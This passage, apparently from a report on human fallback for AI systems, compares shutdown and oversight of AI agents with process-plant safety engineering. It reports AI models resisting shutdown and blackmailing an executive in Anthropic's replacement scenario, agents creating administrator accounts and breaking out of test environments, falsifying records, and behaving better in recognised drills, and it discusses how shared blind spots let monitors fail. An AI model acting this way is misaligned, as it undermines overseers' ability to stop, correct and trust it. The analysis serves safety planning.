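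The dispute is mainly about why models resist shutdown. If they resist because they are intent on finishing a task, developers can reduce the problem with clear priorities and better training. A drive for self-preservation would be harder to remove. But the cause matters less to the person pressing the button than whether the system stops. An instruction that works in 93% of runs is useful, but a plant's safety system at the third reliability level fails less than once in a thousand demands. The comparison is rough because the experiments set up a direct conflict between the task and the shutdown and do not measure how often such conflicts arise in real use.

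A more elaborate test has the same limitation. In *Agentic Misalignment*, published in 2025, Anthropic placed models in a fictional company that was about to replace them. Some blackmailed an executive to prevent it, and Claude Opus 4 did so in 96% of runs in one version. The scenario left the model few other ways to reach its goal. When Anthropic asked Claude to consider whether the situation was real, it blackmailed much more often in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested (7%). This suggests that the models were not just playing along with an obvious story, though what a model writes about its beliefs may not be accurate. Anthropic had seen no such behaviour in real deployments at the time.

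### Stopping agents in real use

Real incidents are better evidence of whether people can stop agents, but there are few of them. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that, during limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, the company saw failures that its tests before deployment had missed. It paused access, which evidently worked, and added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access.

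The agents in the Hugging Face incident could also be stopped. OpenAI's technical report describes no attempt by the agents to keep running once staff began ending the tests on 19 July. Finding everything that had to stop was harder. The company reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work using that family of models, then found another copy and shut it down on 29 July. In the first hours of 20 July alone, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Stopping an agent does not undo such changes, and another agent may be able to use them later.

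There is good evidence that people can stop agents that do not resist, and no clear case of an agent in real use resisting a shutdown. But the incidents undermine one assumption behind the reliability figures for plants. Engineers test a shutdown valve regularly and assume that it will work as well in an emergency as in the test. This is reasonable if the optimizer has no influence over the valve. An agent that can reach its own off switch might disable it just when people need it.

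Suppose an off switch fails in one test out of 1,000, but in one real emergency out of 20 the agent has already disabled it. The switch would then fail in about 5% of emergencies, roughly 50 times as often as the tests suggest. More tests of the same kind would not reveal this. The people responsible for the switch would have to put it on equipment that the agent cannot reach, then check the isolation by having other agents try to reach it.

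## Where the comparison with process plants breaks down

A plant optimizer can't tamper with its own off switch, so lessons from a distillation column may not apply to an AI agent that might be able to. But agents also differ from optimizers in ways that make it easier for people to take over. The table compares a learned optimizer with an agent that can use a company's computers.

| Feature | Plant optimizer | General-purpose AI agent | Effect on human fallback |
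|---|---|---|---|
| Range of actions | A fixed set of valves and setpoints | Anything its accounts and tools allow, including writing new tools | Harder |
| Known physics | Limits how fast the process can change | Says little about most tasks | Harder |
| Separate protective layer | Sensors and valves with fixed limits | Permissions and monitors, but no general measure of danger | Harder |
| Safe state | Engineers define one for each unit | Depends on the task, and is often the last saved version | Mixed |
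| Number of copies | Usually one per unit | Sometimes hundreds, often of the same model | Mixed |
| Speed | The process sets the deadline | Faster than people can read, but often with no deadline | Mixed |
| Model of its overseers | None | Can reason about who is watching and what they will do | Harder |

### Differences that make fallback harder

A plant optimizer can only adjust a known set of equipment, and even then people struggle to list everything it should avoid. An agent that can write and run its own programs isn't limited to a fixed set of actions. A company can restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it an account that can't delete files or spend money. This makes the agent more like a plant optimizer, but it can then do less of the work the company wanted it for.

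The water utility could calculate its 90 minutes because people can measure how fast water leaves a tank. Staff have no similar equation for an agent that has introduced an error into a payroll program. The error may have no effect until payday, or thousands of people may already have been paid the wrong amount. Staff can estimate the time budget from what they know of the task, but they can't calculate it from a sensor reading.

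A pressure switch can stop a column without information about the optimizer's goal. An AI agent's payment to a fraudster, however, may differ from a payment to a supplier only in the account number. Spending limits would miss a small fraudulent payment, so a company may use a second AI model to judge each action. Two models with similar training may miss the same problems, much as ice can disable three identical sensors at once.

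Suppose an agent makes a harmful mistake in 1% of its tasks, and the monitor misses 5% of those mistakes. If it is equally likely to miss every type of mistake, one task in 2,000 does harm that nobody catches. But if the monitor can't recognise half of the agent's mistakes and misses 5% of the rest, it misses 52.5% overall, and about one task in 190 does uncaught harm.

The number of agents also makes oversight harder. If each agent needs five minutes of attention per hour, one person can supervise twelve agents, and 64 agents would need more than five people. A flaw in the underlying model could also affect every copy on the same day. A company staffed to take over from one failed agent would then have to take over from all of them.

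Finally, a plant optimizer has no information about who is on shift, while an AI agent may be able to read the rota and the monitoring rules. Agents have already falsified records and, in experiments, prevented their own shutdown. An agent might also recognise a drill and behave better in it than in an emergency.

### Differences that make fallback easier

Programmers can restore yesterday's version of a program, but nobody can return a column in a process plant to exactly the state it was in yesterday. Restoring an old version works best when little else has changed since. A shop that restores a week-old database loses a week of orders unless it kept a separate record of them.

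Copying also makes realistic drills safe. A software company can copy its programs exactly as the agents left them, switch off the agents and ask engineers to repair a planted fault while customers keep using the original. Several teams can do the drill from the same starting state.

Much of an agent's work can also wait. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a report on how AI speeds up the company's research, describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave the problem to Claude, which found the cause in about two hours. The company estimates this would normally take two to three days. Without Claude, the engineers would have lost those days but probably nothing worse, whereas a plant operator who took days to understand a column in trouble would be far too late.

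An older model may also be able to take over, if it can continue where the newer one stopped. Engineers would have to build a substitute controller for a plant, whereas an AI provider usually has an earlier model already.

### Taking over software that AI wrote

Large programs written by AI are the nearest thing outside industry to a plant at an unfamiliar operating point. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one in detail. Bun runs JavaScript programs, and its command-line program gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many common memory errors. The translation took 11 days with one engineer supervising. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so he is an interested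 party.

At the peak, about 64 agents worked at once, writing around 1,300 lines a minute. Two minutes into the full run, some of them began discarding or setting aside each other's unfinished work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid the commands responsible. When tests later overloaded the computer, he wrote that they "needed stronger isolation than 'please'" and used the operating system to limit memory and processor use. The machine still crashed several times.

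He could supervise so many agents because he mostly corrected the process instead of individual lines of code. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for errors, seeing only its changes and not its reasoning. All of them were Claude, so they could have shared blind spots. Bun's existing test suite was the better safeguard, because it had more than a million checks and did not depend on which programming language Bun was written in.

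Taking over halfway would have been very hard. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the agents finished the first translation in about two days, but none of it could yet be compiled into a working program. An engineer who stepped in then would have inherited hundreds of thousands of lines of code that had never run. Halting would have been easy, because the old version still worked and Sumner could have thrown the new one away.

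The finished port passed every test and fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version, but it also introduced 19 known faults, which the team has since repaired. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, the program needed a step that was inside a check. Zig always runs such a step, but Rust removes it from the version users receive. An engineer who relied on her knowledge of Zig could easily miss this, just as an operator's usual valve correction can be wrong at a new operating point.

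Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, now runs on the Rust port of Bun. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust files in his copy of the agent. A serious fault in Bun could therefore disable the agent that engineers would probably use to fix it, unless they had kept an older copy.

Sumner says that anyone who understands the Zig code also understands the translation. That is plausible because he asked for a mechanical translation that kept the original structure, which is like keeping a plant's optimizer close to familiar settings. His team had also written or maintained the original. The claim would be much less plausible for new staff, or for a program that agents had designed themselves.

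Programs like that may become common. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. Other companies have moved more slowly. According to a study in *Science* cited by Fortune (2026), AI wrote about 29% of Python functions on GitHub in the United States and a smaller share elsewhere.

Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company warns that this overstates the gain in productivity, but people still have to understand the code if they are to maintain it without AI. The time they would need to catch up is:

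catch-up time = time worked with AI × (lines added per day − lines learned per day) ÷ lines learned per day

Suppose agents add 800 lines of code a day for each engineer, and she learns 200 of them well enough to repair them. After a year of 250 working days, there are 150,000 lines she doesn't know, and learning them at the same rate would take another 750 working days. She would only need to know the parts that break and whatever those parts affect, but she can't tell in advance which parts those will be.

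There are signs that people at Anthropic are losing track of their work. The company says human review of code has become a bottleneck. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Staff correct Claude or take over from it less often than they did a year ago, which is a sign of better AI but also gives them less practice. Many employees, though not all, think Claude's code is now about as good as human code, including in how easily another engineer can understand it and build on it.

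None of this measures how well people could maintain the code alone. Anthropic has also analysed about 400,000 coding sessions, partly to see whether people without formal coding experience can direct an agent. Directing an agent is a different skill from continuing without one, just as working with a chess engine differs from playing chess alone. Mitchell and colleagues also raise a concern about programmers who trust code because it passed its tests. That concern applies here, since Bun's 19 faults got past more than a million checks.

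To maintain such software without the agents, a company would need engineers who know how its parts fit together, tests that the agents did not write, and a record of why the code is the way it is. Sumner's project had all of these, including a written guide to the translation. The company would also have to accept slower work. It could test its plan by having one group of engineers repair a copy of a translated program they once maintained, and another group repair a copy of a program that only agents had worked on.

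### Whether ordinary safety engineering is enough

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect people and organisations to stay in control of AI, and more and more jobs to consist of controlling it. They call AI "normal" in the sense that electricity and the internet are, which allows for large effects. In slides on the same work, Narayanan expects the major effects to unfold over decades.

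On this view, many lessons from plants should carry over. Narayanan and Kapoor list several ways to control AI, including auditing, monitoring, fail-safes, circuit breakers and formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). They also recommend least privilege, which means giving a system only the access its task requires. None of these depends on a person who can do the AI's job. More broadly, they advise making society more resilient, so that it can absorb failures nobody predicted.

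The incidents of 2026 partly support them, because the remedies for agents that broke out of their test environments were mostly familiar, such as better isolation, faster alerts and records the agents can't change. But they also expect adoption to take decades, which would give organisations time to build and test such protections. At Anthropic, AI went from writing almost none of the code to writing most of it in about fifteen months. Hospitals and water companies will probably move more slowly than an AI developer, but safety plans can no longer all assume slow adoption.

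AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes both that advanced AI will spread slowly and that control is enough if an AI's goals differ from people's. The disagreement matters for fallback because a fail-safe designed for accidents may not hold against a capable system that works around it, a problem that never arises with a safety valve at a plant.

People from both sides later co-wrote *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025). They agreed that developers have not solved alignment (making an AI's goals match what people want), that safety can't depend on training alone, and that AI should not control critical systems autonomously. Taken literally, the last point might also rule out some learned optimizers that already set valves in industrial plants.

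### How people could lose influence without a failed takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that remains even if every AI system does its own task properly. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI does most of this work, institutions have less reason to do what people want, and strikes or refusals to obey put less pressure on them.

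Competition makes it hard to keep people in charge, because a company that does may lose business to one that doesn't. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI can also use the money to influence laws and public opinion, which makes it easier to replace more people. Kulveit and colleagues think that this could eventually leave people unable to command resources or even meet their basic needs, and that nobody has a convincing plan to prevent it.

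Their main concern is that people will lose influence, not that they will be unable to run things without AI. But they also argue that when people expect AI to take over a task, employers stop training staff for it and students stop learning it. The skills needed for fallback can therefore disappear before the automation arrives, whereas Bainbridge's operators lost theirs afterwards.

Every company could also pass its own fallback test while society as a whole would fail. Suppose twenty companies each show that they can run without AI by calling in the same hundred specialists. Each plan works if only one company needs them, but if a flaw in a widely used model forces all twenty to switch off their AI at once, each gets only five. *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) discusses a related worry, that people could lose power for good even if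 they can shut every AI down.

Later that year, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) presented the argument again in a conference paper, *Position*, with the existential risk in its title. *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests measuring how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends unsupervised. It also proposes limits on what AI may do, but describes them as likely to serve mostly as stopgaps, because companies have more reason to evade a limit when it costs them more profit. Companies could have the same incentive to avoid regular drills without AI.

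Critics doubt that the process would go that far. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes, accepts that most people could lose power but argues that those who own capital or run governments would probably keep theirs unless the AI was misaligned. People could tax AI's output and use AI to help them respond to problems as they appeared. Defenders can reply that an AI may do exactly what its company wants while the company serves people less and less. The critics' remedy also assumes that AI is still trustworthy when people need its help, so the remedy is not a human fallback.

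Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that such scenarios leave out resistance. People organise, governments intervene, and the expectation of powerful AI may cause serious conflict before it arrives. Governments have already forced ChatGPT and Claude Fable 5 offline, but they did so soon after release, which does not show that they could do the same after years of dependence.

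A gradual process can also end suddenly. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes small disruptions that weaken society until one critical event causes a catastrophe. In that scenario, people would find out how much ability they had lost only when they needed it.

### Which plant lessons carry over

The lessons about people carry over best to AI systems because they don't depend on the machine. People still need regular practice, drills that start from the state the system actually leaves behind, and enough time to notice, understand and act. Protection independent of the main controller matters even more with AI agents than in process plants.

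Other lessons carry over only under certain conditions:

| Plant lesson | Condition for using it with AI agents |
|---|---|
| Stop automatically at a fixed limit | Something countable, such as money spent, tracks the harm, and every action passes through a point that can block it |
| Halt when in doubt | The task has consistent stopping points, and nobody urgently needs the service |
| Return to a simpler controller | The older model can continue from the current state and does not share the flaw |
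| Keep the system within familiar limits | Technical permissions enforce the limits, so they don't depend on the agent following instructions |
| Let a trained person take over | People have kept up with the work, and there is time to learn what they missed |

Some engineering calculations used for process plants do not apply to AI agents. An engineer can work out how long a tank will take to empty, but has no general formula for how fast an agent's mistake will spread. Past tests are also a weaker guide to emergencies, because an agent may behave differently when it recognises a test, and its developer may replace the model before anyone has collected enough results to estimate a failure rate. Staffing plans that assume units fail one at a time are unsafe when a thousand agents run on the same model, because they could all fail together.
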